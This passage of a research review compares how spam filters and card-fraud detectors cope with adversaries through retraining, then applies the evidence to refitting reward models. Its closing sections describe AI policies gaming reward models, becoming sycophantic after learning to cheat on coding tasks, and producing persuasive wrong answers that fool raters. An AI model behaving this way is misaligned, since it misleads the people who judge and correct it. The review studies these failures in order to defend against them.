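As it aged, the filter became five to ten times worse in one mailbox and perhaps no worse in the other, but it remained usable. Martins da Cruz and Cormack conclude that developers don't always need recent messages to train a filter. They tested only one kind of learned filter, and they warn that the period for which older messages suffice could be longer or shorter at other times.

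Their experiment comes closest to a control without updates, but it does not show what would happen if everybody stopped updating. The spammers were writing for the whole market, not this particular filter, and large providers were presumably updating their own filters all the time. A single neglected filter may lose accuracy slowly because few spammers bother to attack it, but they would have good reason to study a neglected filter closely if it protected hundreds of millions of inboxes.

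The researchers also found that a careless update can be worse than none. When they trained the filter on new spam and old legitimate mail, it began to block many legitimate messages because it had learned to use dates and other header clues to recognise recent messages instead of spam. Once they removed these clues, updating only one kind of mail became useful in the first mailbox. In the second, replacing only the old spam or only the old legitimate mail still tended to increase errors on the other kind. Adding new examples of both kinds worked best.

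### Retraining when performance seems to slip

If a filter's accuracy declines unevenly, retraining on a fixed schedule wastes effort when spam is changing little and may come too late when it is changing quickly. In *Ensembles in Adversarial Classification for Spam*, Chinavle, Kolari and colleagues (2009) tried to retrain only when necessary and without paying anyone for new labels. They worked on spam blogs, which copy text from other websites and add links or advertisements to attract search engines.

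Researchers trained five classifiers to detect spam blogs, each using a different feature, such as a blog's words, outgoing links or HTML tags. They then measured how often each pair agreed. A spammer is unlikely to change every feature at once, so falling agreement suggests that at least one classifier has become unreliable. For example, without retraining, agreement between the classifiers for words and HTML tags fell from 76% on blogs from 2005 to 69.5% on blogs from 2006.

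After every 100 new blogs, the researchers looked for pairs of classifiers whose agreement had fallen below 95% of its original level. They compared several responses to these drops, labeling each new blog with either the combined verdict of the five classifiers or its true label. In the table, each retraining of one classifier counts separately, and the figures are averages over five runs.

| Which classifiers to retrain | Retrainings, own labels | Accuracy, own labels | Retrainings, true labels | Accuracy, true labels |
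|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 93% | 0 | 93% |
| The one in the most weak pairs | 6.8 | 94.9% | 7 | 95.1% |
| All those in weak pairs | 17.6 | 95.0% | 14.75 | 95.9% |
| All five, every time | 65 | 95.1% | 65 | 96.4% |

When the classifiers were retrained on their own labels, about seven retrainings did almost as well as 65. With true labels, retraining more often was 1.3 percentage points better. This fits the experiments on reward models, in which frequent refits helped most when they brought in new judgements. But the difference is only about 20 of the 1,500 test blogs, so chance could explain some of it.

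The experiment's design favoured occasional retraining. Chinavle and colleagues presented the 2006 blogs in random order, which removed any trend within that year. The classifiers therefore faced one sudden change, from 2005 to 2006, and then a stable mixture. A few retrainings are enough under those conditions, but they might not be if spammers kept changing their methods or reacted to each update.

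Even the change between the two years may have had little to do with spammers. The 2005 blogs came from a search engine that had already filtered out some spam, while the 2006 blogs came from a service that had not. The later spam was probably easier to recognise, so classifiers without retraining may normally lose more in a year than the 93% result indicates.

Measuring agreement also fails to reveal a mistake that all the classifiers share. Chinavle and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that shared mistakes become less likely with more classifiers, provided they use different features. A spammer who got past all five would not trigger retraining, and any later retraining would use the classifiers' own labels, which would mark such blogs as legitimate.

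### What large mail providers report

Large providers see far more spam than any of these researchers and can measure what reaches real inboxes, but their published figures are less informative than their access to this data would suggest.

Google states in *Email that keeps your private information safe* that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, including nearly 10 million spam messages a minute. ITPro's *Google claims to block 99.9% of phishing attacks using machine learning* reported the same rate from an earlier Google announcement. The claimed rate has stayed level, but "more than 99.9%" would still be accurate if Gmail had improved from 99.9% to 99.99%, which would cut the share of unwanted messages it misses by a factor of ten.

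A filter can block nearly all spam and still let through a lot of it. Ten million blocked messages a minute is 14.4 billion a day. If that is 99.9% of the spam, about 14 million messages a day get through. If spammers doubled their output, twice as much spam would reach people at the same catch rate.

In late 2024, Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* credited a new language model with blocking 20% more spam than before. The figure may refer to a particular kind of spam or one part of Google's system, since a filter that already blocks 99.9% of spam can't block 20% more of the total. The same announcement reported that users complained of 35% fewer scams in their inboxes during the first month of the holiday season than a year earlier. Complaints are closer to a measure of harm, but they depend on users recognising scams, and the new model may not explain the whole drop because Google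 had introduced several changes over the year.

Microsoft's figures look even better. According to Redmondmag's *New Email Security Transparency Dashboard for Office 365 Defender* (2025), the company put its miss rate for malicious mail at 0.003% and the rate at which it wrongly blocked clean mail at 0.001%. An independent test was less flattering. Virus Bulletin (2026) found that Microsoft 365's basic protection let through the following messages in May 2026:

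- 108 of 25,610 spam messages, or 0.4%
- none of 3,704 phishing messages
- 6 of 234 messages with malware, or 2.6%

The test covered only the basic filter, while Microsoft's figures came from customers with its more advanced product, so the results do not contradict each other. They show how much a miss rate depends on the product and the sample of messages.

The miss rate also depends on when misses are counted, because a filter can remove a message after delivery, once it has learned that the message is dangerous. In an earlier comparison of products that screen mail before delivery, Microsoft counted a threat as missed if a product neither stopped it before delivery nor removed it shortly afterwards. In its latest comparison, Microsoft (2026) counts a threat as missed if the product did not detect it before delivery. Miss rates from the two comparisons are therefore not comparable.

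Removing malicious mail after delivery seems increasingly important to Microsoft. The earlier comparison attributed 45% of these removals to Microsoft's own system and 55% to other companies' add-on products. Datta, in *Microsoft Defender removes 70 per cent of malicious emails*, gives Microsoft's figure in the latest comparison as 70%. If this is again a share of the removals, Microsoft's share has grown, but the figure doesn't mean that it removes 70% of all the malicious mail that gets through. Removal also doesn't protect people who have already opened the message and typed in a password.

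The providers published these figures without saying how often they retrain their filters. Microsoft updates its statistics every quarter, but it may update its filter on a different schedule. Google has claimed that its models adapt faster than any manual system could, but it has not said how many hours or days they take. The providers' results therefore cannot show whether more frequent retraining reduces spam in the inbox.

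### Whether updating holds spam down

The evidence suggests that regular updating keeps the share of spam that gets through roughly level but does not end the contest. *The evolution of spam and SpamAssassin* (2004), an undergraduate project at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, reached this conclusion about a two-year period in which both the filter and the spam changed. Google's steady catch rate over a longer period supports the same conclusion, though the company reports that figure itself.

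SpamAssassin fails the within-round test for reward models, because its new rules matched less and less spam after each release. Large providers seem to pass the round-to-round test, since their catch rates have not obviously fallen from one generation of filters to the next. There is no good evidence that the gap is closing. Spammers still found new methods after six SpamAssassin releases, and Google and Microsoft still announce new defences every year.

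It is much less certain how much of this stability is due to updating. Many spammers adapt slowly or not at all, and one learned filter remained usable for months without updates. Providers also block known senders, limit how much mail an account can send and remove messages after delivery, so a steady catch rate reflects these measures as well as the filter. No large provider is likely to stop updating its filter for a year to measure the effect.

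## Fraud and fake-account detectors retrained on delayed labels

Researchers have measured how card-fraud detectors perform without updates, which they have not done for large providers' spam filters. Payment companies keep records of past transactions and eventually learn which ones were fraudulent, so a researcher can replay the same months with one detector that never updates and others that update monthly, weekly or daily. The main complication is that most labels arrive late.

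### Where the labels come from

Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe a system modelled on the one their industrial partner uses. It has five layers:

1. The payment terminal checks the PIN, the balance and the spending limit.
2. Blocking rules, written by hand, refuse payments that are clearly fraudulent.
3. Scoring rules, also written by hand, rate each authorised payment. A rule might give a high score to a card used on another continent less than an hour earlier.
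4. A classifier trained on past transactions estimates the probability that the payment is fraudulent.
5. Investigators look at the most suspicious payments and call the cardholders.

Investigators can rewrite the rules whenever they notice a new kind of fraud, but the classifier changes only when the company retrains it on labelled transactions, usually at the end of the day.

The investigators' calls produce labels quickly, but for only a few payments. In the experiments, investigators checked 100 alerts a day, while one set of transactions from 2013 averaged 160,000 payments and 304 frauds a day. Every other payment stays unlabelled until the cardholder disputes it. If nobody disputes it within a set time, such as a month, the company assumes it was genuine. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2018) report in *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features*, a study of online purchases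 at Microsoft, that a dispute can take up to several weeks or months to arrive.

The company has to choose how long to wait for fraud reports before it trains on a transaction. Suppose cardholders eventually report 1,000 frauds, but only 600 of them within a week. A company that waits one week trains its classifier on 400 frauds labelled as genuine. Waiting longer corrects most of these labels but makes all the training data older. Frauds that cardholders never notice keep the wrong label permanently.

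The quick labels also cover only payments that the system already flags as suspicious. If investigators checked 100 random payments a day, they would find about one fraud every five days. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues say that investigators would ignore requests to do this because it would take time away from the riskiest cases. A new kind of fraud that the classifier doesn't flag may therefore get no labels until cardholders complain.

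### How the delay limits frequent retraining

Suppose fraudsters start using a method that the detector misses, and labels arrive after exactly seven days.

- Day 0: the first fraudulent payments go through.
- Day 7: their labels arrive.
- Day 8: the latest day on which a detector retrained daily learns from them.
- Day 14: the latest day for a detector retrained weekly.
- Day 37: the latest day for a detector retrained every 30 days.

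With a label delay of 30 days, the last three dates become day 31, day 37 and day 60. Switching from weekly to daily retraining saves up to six days with either delay, which shortens the longest wait by 43% when labels take a week but by only 16% when they take a month. Even hourly retraining could not bring the wait below the label delay.

The attack may be over by the time the detector is retrained. Mao and colleagues describe fraudsters who find a weakness and use stolen cards to make a huge number of purchases in a short time. Retraining can still help against the next attack of the same kind.

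### How much recent labels help

Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015) compared detectors trained on the two kinds of label in an earlier study, *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information*. They assumed a seven-day delay, retrained every detector daily and measured precision, the share of the 100 daily alerts that were frauds.

| Labels used for training | Precision, 2013 | Precision, 2014 |
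|---|---|---|
| Investigators' labels from the last 7 days | 61% | 60% |
| Delayed labels from the 16 days before that | 54% | 55% |
| Both, in one training set | 56% | 56% |
| Both, in two classifiers whose scores are averaged | 70% | 66% |

A detector trained on the investigators' recent labels for only 700 payments outperformed one trained on delayed labels for about 2.6 million. Combining the two sets for training lost most of this advantage because the delayed labels vastly outnumbered the investigators' labels. Training a separate classifier on each set gave the investigators' labels half the weight in the final score.

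The investigators' labels were more recent, but they also came from the kind of suspicious payment the detector has to rank. To isolate the effect of label age, the 2017 study included an idealised detector that received every label immediately. It trained on all payments from the last seven days and beat a detector trained on eight days of payments whose labels arrived a week late. Delay itself therefore makes a detector worse, even when the company retrains it every day.

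More labels can partly make up for the delay. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues raised the delay from 7 to 15 days but also doubled the number of days of investigators' labels from 15 to 30, and the detectors became more precise. Precision also improved when investigators could check more than 100 cards a day, so a company that cannot resolve disputes faster can still gain some precision by hiring investigators.

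A classifier trained only on the investigators' labels was by far the worst at ranking all payments, because it had seen few ordinary ones. The researchers tried to correct this with importance weighting, which Ackermann and colleagues used for reward models, but precision fell. The weights reduce the influence of payments that were especially likely to be checked, which are also the ones most likely to be fraudulent.

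### Never, monthly, weekly or daily

*Incremental learning strategies for credit cards fraud detection* (Lebichot, Paldino and colleagues, 2021) provides the most direct comparison of retraining schedules. The study used about 50 million online card payments made over 153 days, of which 0.2% were fraudulent. The payments came from Worldline, a payment company that employed some of the researchers. All detectors were neural networks of the same design, first trained on 61 days of payments. The researchers assumed that labels arrived seven days late and tested each detector on the same 70 days.

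At each update, some detectors trained from scratch on the latest two months of labelled payments, while others kept their parameters and trained only on the payments labelled since the last update. The table gives the number of frauds in the 100 daily alerts, counted by card, and the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over every possible number of alerts. Random ranking would score about 0.2% on the second measure.

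| Update | Area under curve | Frauds per 100 alerts | Time per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 6.7% | 20.4 | none |
| From scratch, every 30 days | 6.5% | 20.2 | 91 seconds |
| From scratch, daily | 10.0% | 22.8 | 95 seconds |
| Continued, every 30 days | 9.7% | 23.3 | 42 seconds |
| Continued, weekly | 10.3% | 23.0 | 10 seconds |
| Continued, daily | 10.2% | 23.2 | 0.5 seconds |

Daily updates improved the area under the curve by about half, but they added only about three frauds to each day's 100 alerts. The top alerts probably include many obvious frauds that even an old detector catches, so updating makes more difference further down the list.

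Daily updates were no better than weekly ones, and the detector that continued training every 30 days did nearly as well. Because labels were delayed, the newest ones were on average 7 days old with daily updates and 10 days old with weekly updates, a small difference that could explain why the two performed alike. With 30-day updates, the newest labels were on average about three weeks old, so fraud in this period may have changed too slowly for a few weeks to matter much.

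The result for the detector retrained from scratch every 30 days is harder to explain, and Lebichot and colleagues offer no explanation. Its labels were the same age as those of the detector that continued training every 30 days, yet it did no better than a detector without updates. It was retrained at most three times in the 70 days, so one unhelpful month of training data could have affected much of the result.

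The daily share of fraudulent payments varied from 0.10% to 0.34%, and any detector looks more precise when there is more fraud. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with a measure that removes this effect, and reached the same conclusions. They also tested the main methods on a public two-day extract of similar payments, updating hourly instead of daily. The methods ranked similarly, but two days of data are too few to learn much about drift.

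Over ten months, the 2017 study also compared a detector that was never updated with one retrained daily. The researchers wrote that the detector without updates did better, and took this as proof that the data had changed. That conclusion makes sense only if they meant that the retrained detector did better, so this comparison adds little.

### What a detector forgets when it updates

A detector trained only on new payments can become worse at recognising old kinds of fraud. Lebichot, Siblini and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment of catastrophic forgetting in continual credit card fraud detection*, measured this on a set of payments with the same size, length and share of fraud as in the 2021 study. After each update, they tested the detector again on every earlier day. Their measure of forgetting is

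forgetting = (precision just after learning that day's labels − precision now) / precision just after learning that day's labels

A detector has forgotten 20% if 30 of its top 100 alerts for a given day were correct just after it was trained on that day's labels, but only 24 are correct two months later.

Detectors that continued training on only each new day's labels forgot a lot. Mixing old payments into the training data helped, as keeping old labels did in the reward-model experiments. But European data-protection law limits how long companies can store payment records, so the researchers considered this method unusable in practice. Training on artificial payments generated to resemble the old ones prevented about as much forgetting.

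The researchers' preferred detector averaged ten neural networks and updated only the last layer of each. It found 25.4 frauds per 100 alerts, compared with 23.0 for a single network that updated all its layers and 20.5 for one that never updated. The better design thus caught about as many additional frauds as daily updating did. Keeping the other layers fixed also helped the detector recover when an unusual day's data skewed the last layer. Another group of ten networks, trained to make different mistakes, found 26.2 frauds per 100 alerts but retained less of what they had learned from earlier data.

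It is unclear how much forgetting adds to fraud losses. It causes losses only if old kinds of fraud come back, and five months of payment data is too short a period to test whether a detector that has forgotten the fraud patterns of one Christmas does badly at the next. The researchers leave that test for later work.

### Updating the inputs instead of the model

Mao and colleagues found a way for a detector to respond to new fraud without retraining. They gave the model extra inputs describing how much recent fraud had involved each product, email domain or billing country, and the system recalculated these inputs every day.

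One input compares a product's share of fraudulent purchases with its share of legitimate ones:

weight of evidence = ln(share of fraudulent purchases / share of legitimate purchases)

If a product accounts for 5% of fraudulent purchases and 1% of legitimate ones, its weight of evidence is ln 5, or about 1.6. If fraudsters then switch to other products and its share of fraudulent purchases falls to 0.5%, its weight of evidence falls to about −0.7. Once the model has learned that a high value indicates a higher risk of fraud, it can apply this to whichever product fraudsters are targeting.

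The researchers calculated each input over the last four weeks and the last eight. A higher fraud rate over four weeks than over eight suggests a recent attack. But these inputs depend on delayed labels too. Suppose a product's true fraud rate stays at 2%, and half of the disputes from the last four weeks have not arrived yet. The four-week rate then appears to be 1% and the eight-week rate 1.5%, as if fraud were falling. A model trained on similarly delayed inputs can learn to allow for this if the delay stays about the same.

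Some signals arrive sooner but are less reliable. If a company has human reviewers, their decisions arrive within minutes or hours. The system's own refusals are available almost immediately, but treating them as proven fraud can reinforce the detector's mistakes.

Mao and colleagues tested the extra inputs on purchases from two Microsoft business partners. When the detector was set to mistakenly flag 0.5% of legitimate purchases, the extra inputs increased the fraud caught by 2.2% for one partner and 12.3% for the other. At the same level of fraud caught, they reduced mistaken flags by about 20% and 31%.

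These figures do not measure how well the method handles later fraud, because the researchers split the purchases at random, using 70% for training and 30% for testing. Even the model without the extra inputs was therefore trained on purchases from the same weeks it was tested on. The researchers also show a comparison on later purchases, in which the model with the extra inputs deteriorated much less than the one without, but they give no figures for it. Microsoft's own evaluation is the only evidence for these gains.

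### Whether retraining is worth its cost

An update that takes half a second of computing is cheap, but a company also has to check the new detector before relying on it. Cash App's *When to Retrain a Machine Learning Model*, a summary of research presented in 2025 by the payment company and academic collaborators, treats the choice of schedule as a trade-off:

total cost = cost of one retraining × number of retrainings + total cost of the model's errors

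Suppose retraining costs 8 units and each week of a model's age adds 1 unit to the weekly cost of its errors. The average weekly costs, excluding the cost of errors that even a new model makes, are as follows.

| Weeks between retrainings | Retraining | Ageing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 1 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

Retraining every four weeks is cheapest. If labels arrive four weeks late, even a new model is four weeks out of date, which adds 4 units to the weekly cost of every schedule. Four weeks remains the best interval, but its weekly cost rises from 3.5 to 7.5. In this example, a company could gain more by getting labels sooner than by improving its schedule.

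In practice, nobody knows in advance how fast a model will deteriorate. The researchers' method forecasts this from the performance of earlier models and estimates how uncertain the forecast is. It recommends retraining if a cautious estimate of the total cost is lower with retraining than without.

Such forecasts are difficult for fraud because the company learns how well its current model is doing only when the labels arrive, and a sudden attack may look nothing like the gradual decline in its records. Cash App says the problem is especially important in detecting harmful activity, but its summary gives no results for fraud.

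### Telling fraudsters' reactions from ordinary drift

A detector can become outdated even if no fraudster reacts to it. The survey *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (Lucas and Jurgovsky, 2020) lists seasonal changes in customers' habits and changes in fraudsters' strategies as separate causes. Retraining may help with both, but only the change in strategies resembles a contest between fraudsters and the detector, and the studies rarely distinguish the two causes.

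In the 2013 data, precision fell substantially in December. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues attributed this to Christmas shopping, which is plausible because unusual purchases by honest customers can look like fraud. Fraudsters may also have changed their methods to exploit the busy season. The researchers acknowledge that they had no independent record of when or how the data changed.

They therefore created sudden changes by joining payments from different months, such as October 2013 and September 2014. In a larger test with ten joins, precision fell by 12.5% after the join for a detector that used only delayed labels, and by 7.7% for one that gave extra weight to investigators' more recent labels. This suggests that recent labels help a detector adapt. But a join changes the customers, the fraudsters and the amount of fraud at once, and after one join in the 2015 study, precision rose from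 60% to 71%.

Lebichot and colleagues measured the combined effect of all changes. They found that updating helped, but the benefit could have come entirely from changes in what honest customers bought.

Mao and colleagues came closer to separating the causes, because their inputs compare fraudulent purchases with legitimate ones. In one example, fraudsters were targeting one product on 1 March and a different one by 15 April. This is a change in fraud rather than in ordinary shopping, but it doesn't show that the detector drove the fraudsters away from the first product. They may have followed demand or run out of cards that worked for that product.

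A researcher could separate changes in fraud from changes in shopping by training one detector on new frauds and old genuine payments, and another on old frauds and new genuine payments. The researcher would first have to remove dates and similar clues, as Martins da Cruz and Cormack did with spam.

A replay can't show whether fraudsters react to a new detector, because it uses past payments, which fraudsters made in response to whatever system was running at the time. A company could test for reactions by introducing a new detector in randomly chosen regions or shops at different times and checking whether fraud changes there first. Because none of these studies did this, they can't show how strongly fraudsters respond to retraining. In the theory of Perdomo and colleagues, the strength of that response determines whether repeated retraining converges.

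### How long suspended Twitter accounts lasted

Social networks face a similar problem with spam accounts, and a suspension can serve as a delayed label. In *Badly Evolved?*, Alfifi and Caverlee (2017) studied all 9.3 billion Arabic tweets from 2015. Twitter eventually suspended 6.2 million of the 26.7 million accounts that posted them. About 90% of the suspended accounts lasted less than 40 days, but the rest lasted longer, some for years.

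The researchers compared 17,909 long-lived accounts that had tweeted in at least six different months of 2015 with an equal number that lasted no more than 30 days. The long-lived accounts had posted about 2,400 tweets each, against about 800 for the short-lived ones. A detector that quickly removes nine accounts in ten can therefore still leave a large share of the spam online.

These accounts do not seem to have survived by changing their behaviour. They posted about much the same topics every month, and Alfifi and Caverlee concluded that most were detectable early in their lives. But they repeated themselves more towards the end, which may have exposed them. The accounts also had different purposes. Some sold retweets or advertised websites, while others promoted the Islamic State, so Twitter probably suspended them for different reasons and by different methods.

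The 90% figure covers only accounts that Twitter eventually suspended. Suppose there are 1,000 spam accounts, and Twitter suspends 540 within 40 days, another 60 later and the remaining 400 never. The study would report that 90% of suspensions happened within 40 days, although Twitter had suspended only 54% of all spam accounts by then.

There is some evidence of change over the years, but it is hard to interpret. A 2011 study found that Twitter suspended 77% of spam accounts within a day of their first tweet. In the Arabic data, only half of the suspended accounts were caught after their first tweet. Alfifi and Caverlee suggest that spammers may have become more sophisticated, or that Twitter's controls may have been less effective in Arabic. They also found that the volume of Arabic tweets halved during 2015 while the number of active users stayed about the same, which they attribute to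 a crackdown on spam. Retrained detectors, new rules or more staff could all have contributed. Measuring how quickly spammers recovered would require tracking the supply of new accounts after the crackdown.

### Why loss totals don't measure the detector

Total losses from fraud might seem to be a simpler test. The 2021 study by Lebichot and colleagues cites a forecast from the payments industry that these losses would fall for the first time in decades, and credits better detection. But losses also depend on how much people spend and how often fraudsters try:

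losses = total spending × share of spending that fraudsters attempt to steal × share of attempts that succeed

In the following made-up example, the detector improves but losses rise.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $1,000 billion | $1,100 billion |
| Attempted fraud, as a share of spending | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Share of attempted fraud that succeeds | 40% | 35% |
| Losses | $1.2 billion | $1.54 billion |

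Losses rise by 28% because fraudsters try more often and people spend more. Dividing losses by total spending removes only the effect of higher spending, so the loss rate still rises, from 0.12% to 0.14%. Losses can also fall while the detector gets worse, if fraudsters make fewer attempts.

Mao and colleagues note that when a merchant improves its defences, fraudsters may look for another weakness or turn their attention elsewhere. One company's losses can then fall because the fraud has moved to another company. Loss figures for the most recent months are also incomplete, for the same reason that labels are late.

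The share of attempted fraud that a detector stops would be a better measure, but a company can't calculate it from its ordinary records, because nobody finds out whether a refused payment would have led to a dispute. If the company counts every refusal as fraud prevented, a detector that refuses more honest customers appears to have improved. The company could estimate the share by letting through a small random sample of the payments its detector would refuse and waiting for disputes. It would have to accept the losses on that sample, and the result would arrive as late as any other label.

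## How far the spam and fraud evidence applies to reward models

Operators have updated spam filters and fraud detectors far more often than any developer is known to have refitted a reward model, and the updated systems have stayed useful. Whether refitting can also keep reward models useful depends on how similar the two situations are, and they differ in at least six ways.

| Condition | Spam and fraud | Reward models | Effect on refitting reward models |
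|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Senders see only whether some messages or payments got through | The policy receives a score for every response it writes in training | Harder |
| Control | The operator cannot reset the senders | The developer can stop, restart or restrain the policy | Easier |
| Labels | Victims usually know that someone cheated them, but may report it late | Raters can label any response on request, but a good-looking answer may fool them | Easier to get labels in time, harder to get correct ones |
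| Number of adversaries | Many senders, some of whom keep using detected methods | One policy, which shifts as a whole | Harder, though the shift is easier to notice |
| Cost | Senders stop when evasion no longer pays | Optimisation continues as long as the developer runs it | Harder, unless the KL penalty is strong |
| Standard of success | A filter may let a little through | One exploit can spread to most responses | Harder |

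### What the two situations have in common

Spam filters, fraud detectors and reward models are all scoring rules fitted to labels of past behaviour, and the behaviour then changes in response to the rules. Spammers can read SpamAssassin's rules or guess a private filter's rules from what gets through, while a policy responds to its reward model's scores. *"In vivo" spam filtering* attributes the change in spam partly to new products and scams coming into fashion and partly to improvements in the filters. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* similarly says that repairing a reward model changes what the policy is optimised against.

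*Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) defines adversarial drift as drift that changes only the malicious examples, depends on the classifier in use, and makes that classifier perform worse. Over-optimisation has the last two characteristics, since the errors a policy can exploit depend on the reward model, and exploiting them makes the model's scores a worse guide to quality. It lacks the first because training the policy changes good responses as well as bad ones.

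Kantchelian, Afroz and colleagues (2013) studied adversarial drift in malware. Two of their proposals address problems that later appeared in a reward-model refit. Baqazi calls these proposals isolation and responsiveness in *Approaches to Adversarial Drift*, a set of slides on their paper.

Isolation means training separate classifiers for separate families of malware, so that a change in one family need not affect detection of the others. Responsiveness means that a retrained detector must correctly classify the examples that people have just labelled. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this, because it minimises total error and can leave some examples misclassified. One solution is to add a blacklist and whitelist that override the classifier on known cases.

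The counselling refit by Baldo and colleagues seems to have lacked both properties. It was not fully responsive, because some known exploits remained afterwards. The new reward model may also have learned to favour very short replies, the kind of side effect that isolation is meant to prevent. Their list of penalties works more like a blacklist, with a separate deduction for each flaw. But a language model has to recognise each flaw in new wording, whereas a blacklist entry can identify an exact file.

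Researchers in both fields also retrain on simulated attacks. *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* (2016) describes a procedure, usable with any learning algorithm, that searches for ways past a classifier and retrains it on them. Kantchelian's later thesis, *Taming Evasions in Machine Learning Based Detection Pipelines*, describes a method that repeatedly constructs evasions and adds a small classifier to correct each set. On a benchmark task, this made a group of decision trees five times less susceptible to evasion.

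Bukharin and colleagues use the same approach on reward models and describe their policy's search as an adversarial attack. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) broadens the parallel by treating reward models as one of several kinds of text-scoring model. Its most heavily hardened reward model had a higher loss on held-out data than the ordinary one, yet a language-model judge preferred the policies trained against the hardened model. Those policies also tended to stay closer to their starting point, so milder optimisation may explain part of the benefit.

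These parallels are good evidence that the two fields can share methods, but weaker evidence that the methods will work equally well in both, which depends on the conditions in the table.

### Access to scores and control over training

A spammer usually has to find a filter's weaknesses by trial and error. Sethi and Kantardzic describe an attack in which the attacker starts from one example, submits variations of it and keeps those the classifier accepts. The attacker then blends the accepted examples and alters them slightly to produce a varied set of attacks. At each step, the attacker learns only whether the classifier accepted an example.

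Suppose a message matches six rules worth 1.5 points each, and the filter blocks anything that scores 5 or more. If the spammer removes one sign of spam, the score falls from 9 to 7.5. The filter still blocks the message, so the spammer can't tell that the edit helped. By contrast, when a reward model scores one of a policy's responses 1.5 points higher than the others, training immediately makes that kind of response more likely, even if its score is still far from the best possible.

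The policy also gets much more of this information. In the counselling run, the reward model scored 102,400 replies in 200 steps. A policy is therefore likely to find a new reward model's errors much sooner than a spammer finds a new filter's.

Developers can partly make up for this because they control training. If a policy finds new exploits, they can discard it before anyone uses it, whereas a spam filter's operator learns what real spammers will do only after releasing the filter.

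Sethi and Kantardzic distinguish defences that delay a successful attack from those that help a system recover afterwards. A developer can recover simply by going back to an earlier version of the policy, and in Wolf and colleagues' simulations, restarting worked better than continuing from a damaged policy. But someone has to notice the damage first, and OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o only after releasing it to users.

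### Late labels and wrong labels

Card companies may wait weeks for a customer to dispute a payment, and their investigators mainly check payments that already look suspicious. The wait for labels can make retraining a fraud detector daily little better than retraining it weekly. It need not limit reward models, because developers can have raters judge any response as soon as the policy generates it, including responses chosen at random.

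The larger problem for reward models is that the labels may be wrong. Kantchelian and colleagues describe a related problem for classifiers, called data nullification. As Sethi and Kantardzic summarise it, attackers learn enough about the training data to make their examples indistinguishable from legitimate ones. Retraining on the same features then fails, so people have to examine the attacks and find new features that distinguish them from legitimate examples.

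Suppose 1,000 payments are identical in every recorded detail, and 50 of them are fraudulent. Any classifier has to give all 1,000 the same score. But cardholders can report the 50 frauds, so the company can see that its records are missing something and start collecting more information, such as details of the device used.

A persuasive wrong answer causes a worse problem, because if raters can't tell it from a correct one, the developer gets no equivalent of the cardholders' complaints. Adding features to the reward model would not help until the developer found a better way to judge the answers.

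*Man vs. Machine* (2014), a study of how to detect malicious crowdsourcing workers, warns that attackers can also sabotage a model by polluting its training data. In RLHF, the policy writes many of the responses that raters label for the next refit, so it can pollute that data without any intent to sabotage. The more convincing wrong answers that Wen and colleagues observed would pollute the labels for a refit.

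### One policy instead of many senders

A filter's overall catch rate can look good even if it does badly against spammers who adapt. Suppose 100 spammers send equal amounts of mail. Ninety keep using old methods, and the filter catches 99% of their messages. Ten adapt, and it catches only 20% of theirs. The overall catch rate is still about 91%. A policy trained by reinforcement learning is more like the ten who adapt, because every update responds to the current reward model.

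Many spammers in Guerra and colleagues' archive of real spam also kept using methods that the newest filters almost always caught. Spam filters' record therefore probably overstates how well regular retraining would work against a single adversary that always adapts.

A policy's responses are also correlated, because the same parameters produce all of them. An update that makes "Okay" more likely in reply to one patient will usually make it more likely in reply to others. *A Research Agenda* (2019) points out that most research on attacks against classifiers has assumed that the attacking examples are independent, and calls for more work on correlated attacks. In one case in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, a policy exploited a bonus for apologies so persistently that training collapsed.

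Exploitation can spread between tasks. Beigi and colleagues trained a policy to cheat on coding tasks and found that it also became more sycophantic, although its reward did not directly encourage this. Transfer between domains can also help the developer, since a detector trained on exploits in one domain helped suppress them in others.

Having only one policy to watch also helps. A developer who reads 100 replies will easily notice a habit that appears in 60 of them, whereas a small group of successful spammers can be hard to find in a large archive. Kantchelian's thesis used a measure of repetition to detect comment spam on social media, with precision 15 percentage points higher than that of an existing system. A developer could try a similar measure on large batches of a policy's responses to find habits that raters miss when they compare two at a time.

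### What exploitation costs and how far it spreads

In Dalvi and colleagues' model, spammers disguise a message only if getting it through the filter is worth more than the disguise costs. An imperfect filter can therefore succeed by making evasion unprofitable. A policy has no expenses or profits, so training continues to favour an exploit even when it raises the reward only slightly.

The KL penalty is the closest equivalent to a spammer's costs, and the developer decides how large it is. If training reaches the best trade-off between reward and penalty, a habit that starts in a share p of responses spreads to half of them once its bonus reaches

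β × ln[(1 − p)/p]

With β at 0.1, a habit that starts in 1% of responses needs a bonus of 0.46 to reach half of them, and one that starts in one response in a million needs 1.38. With β at 0.0001, those bonuses fall to about 0.0005 and 0.0014. A strong penalty can therefore make many exploits not worth learning, especially rare ones, but a weak penalty has little effect on them. The penalty also holds back good habits, whereas a filter can make spam less profitable without making legitimate mail much harder to send.

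A small error can also do more damage in a reward model than in a spam filter. If a filter misses 1% of spam and spammers don't adapt, 1% gets through, which most users can tolerate. But if a reward model overrates a habit found in 1% of a policy's responses, optimisation can spread that habit to most of them. We therefore can't use a filter's acceptable miss rate to judge how many errors a reward model can safely have.

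### Why a high score is not an attack

Early research on spam treated filtering as a zero-sum game. *Strategic Classification* (2015) explains that such games are a poor model when both sides can gain, as when a good college admits a good student. Training a policy is usually like this. If a counselling policy learns to acknowledge what a patient has just said, both its score and the quality of its replies may rise.

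Refitting a reward model has a different aim from refitting a spam filter. An ideal filter would still classify a message as spam however the spammer reworded it. A reward model that gave every version of a response the same score would be impossible to exploit, but a policy could learn nothing from it. Refitting therefore has to remove undeserved score increases while keeping deserved ones, which become harder to identify as responses improve.

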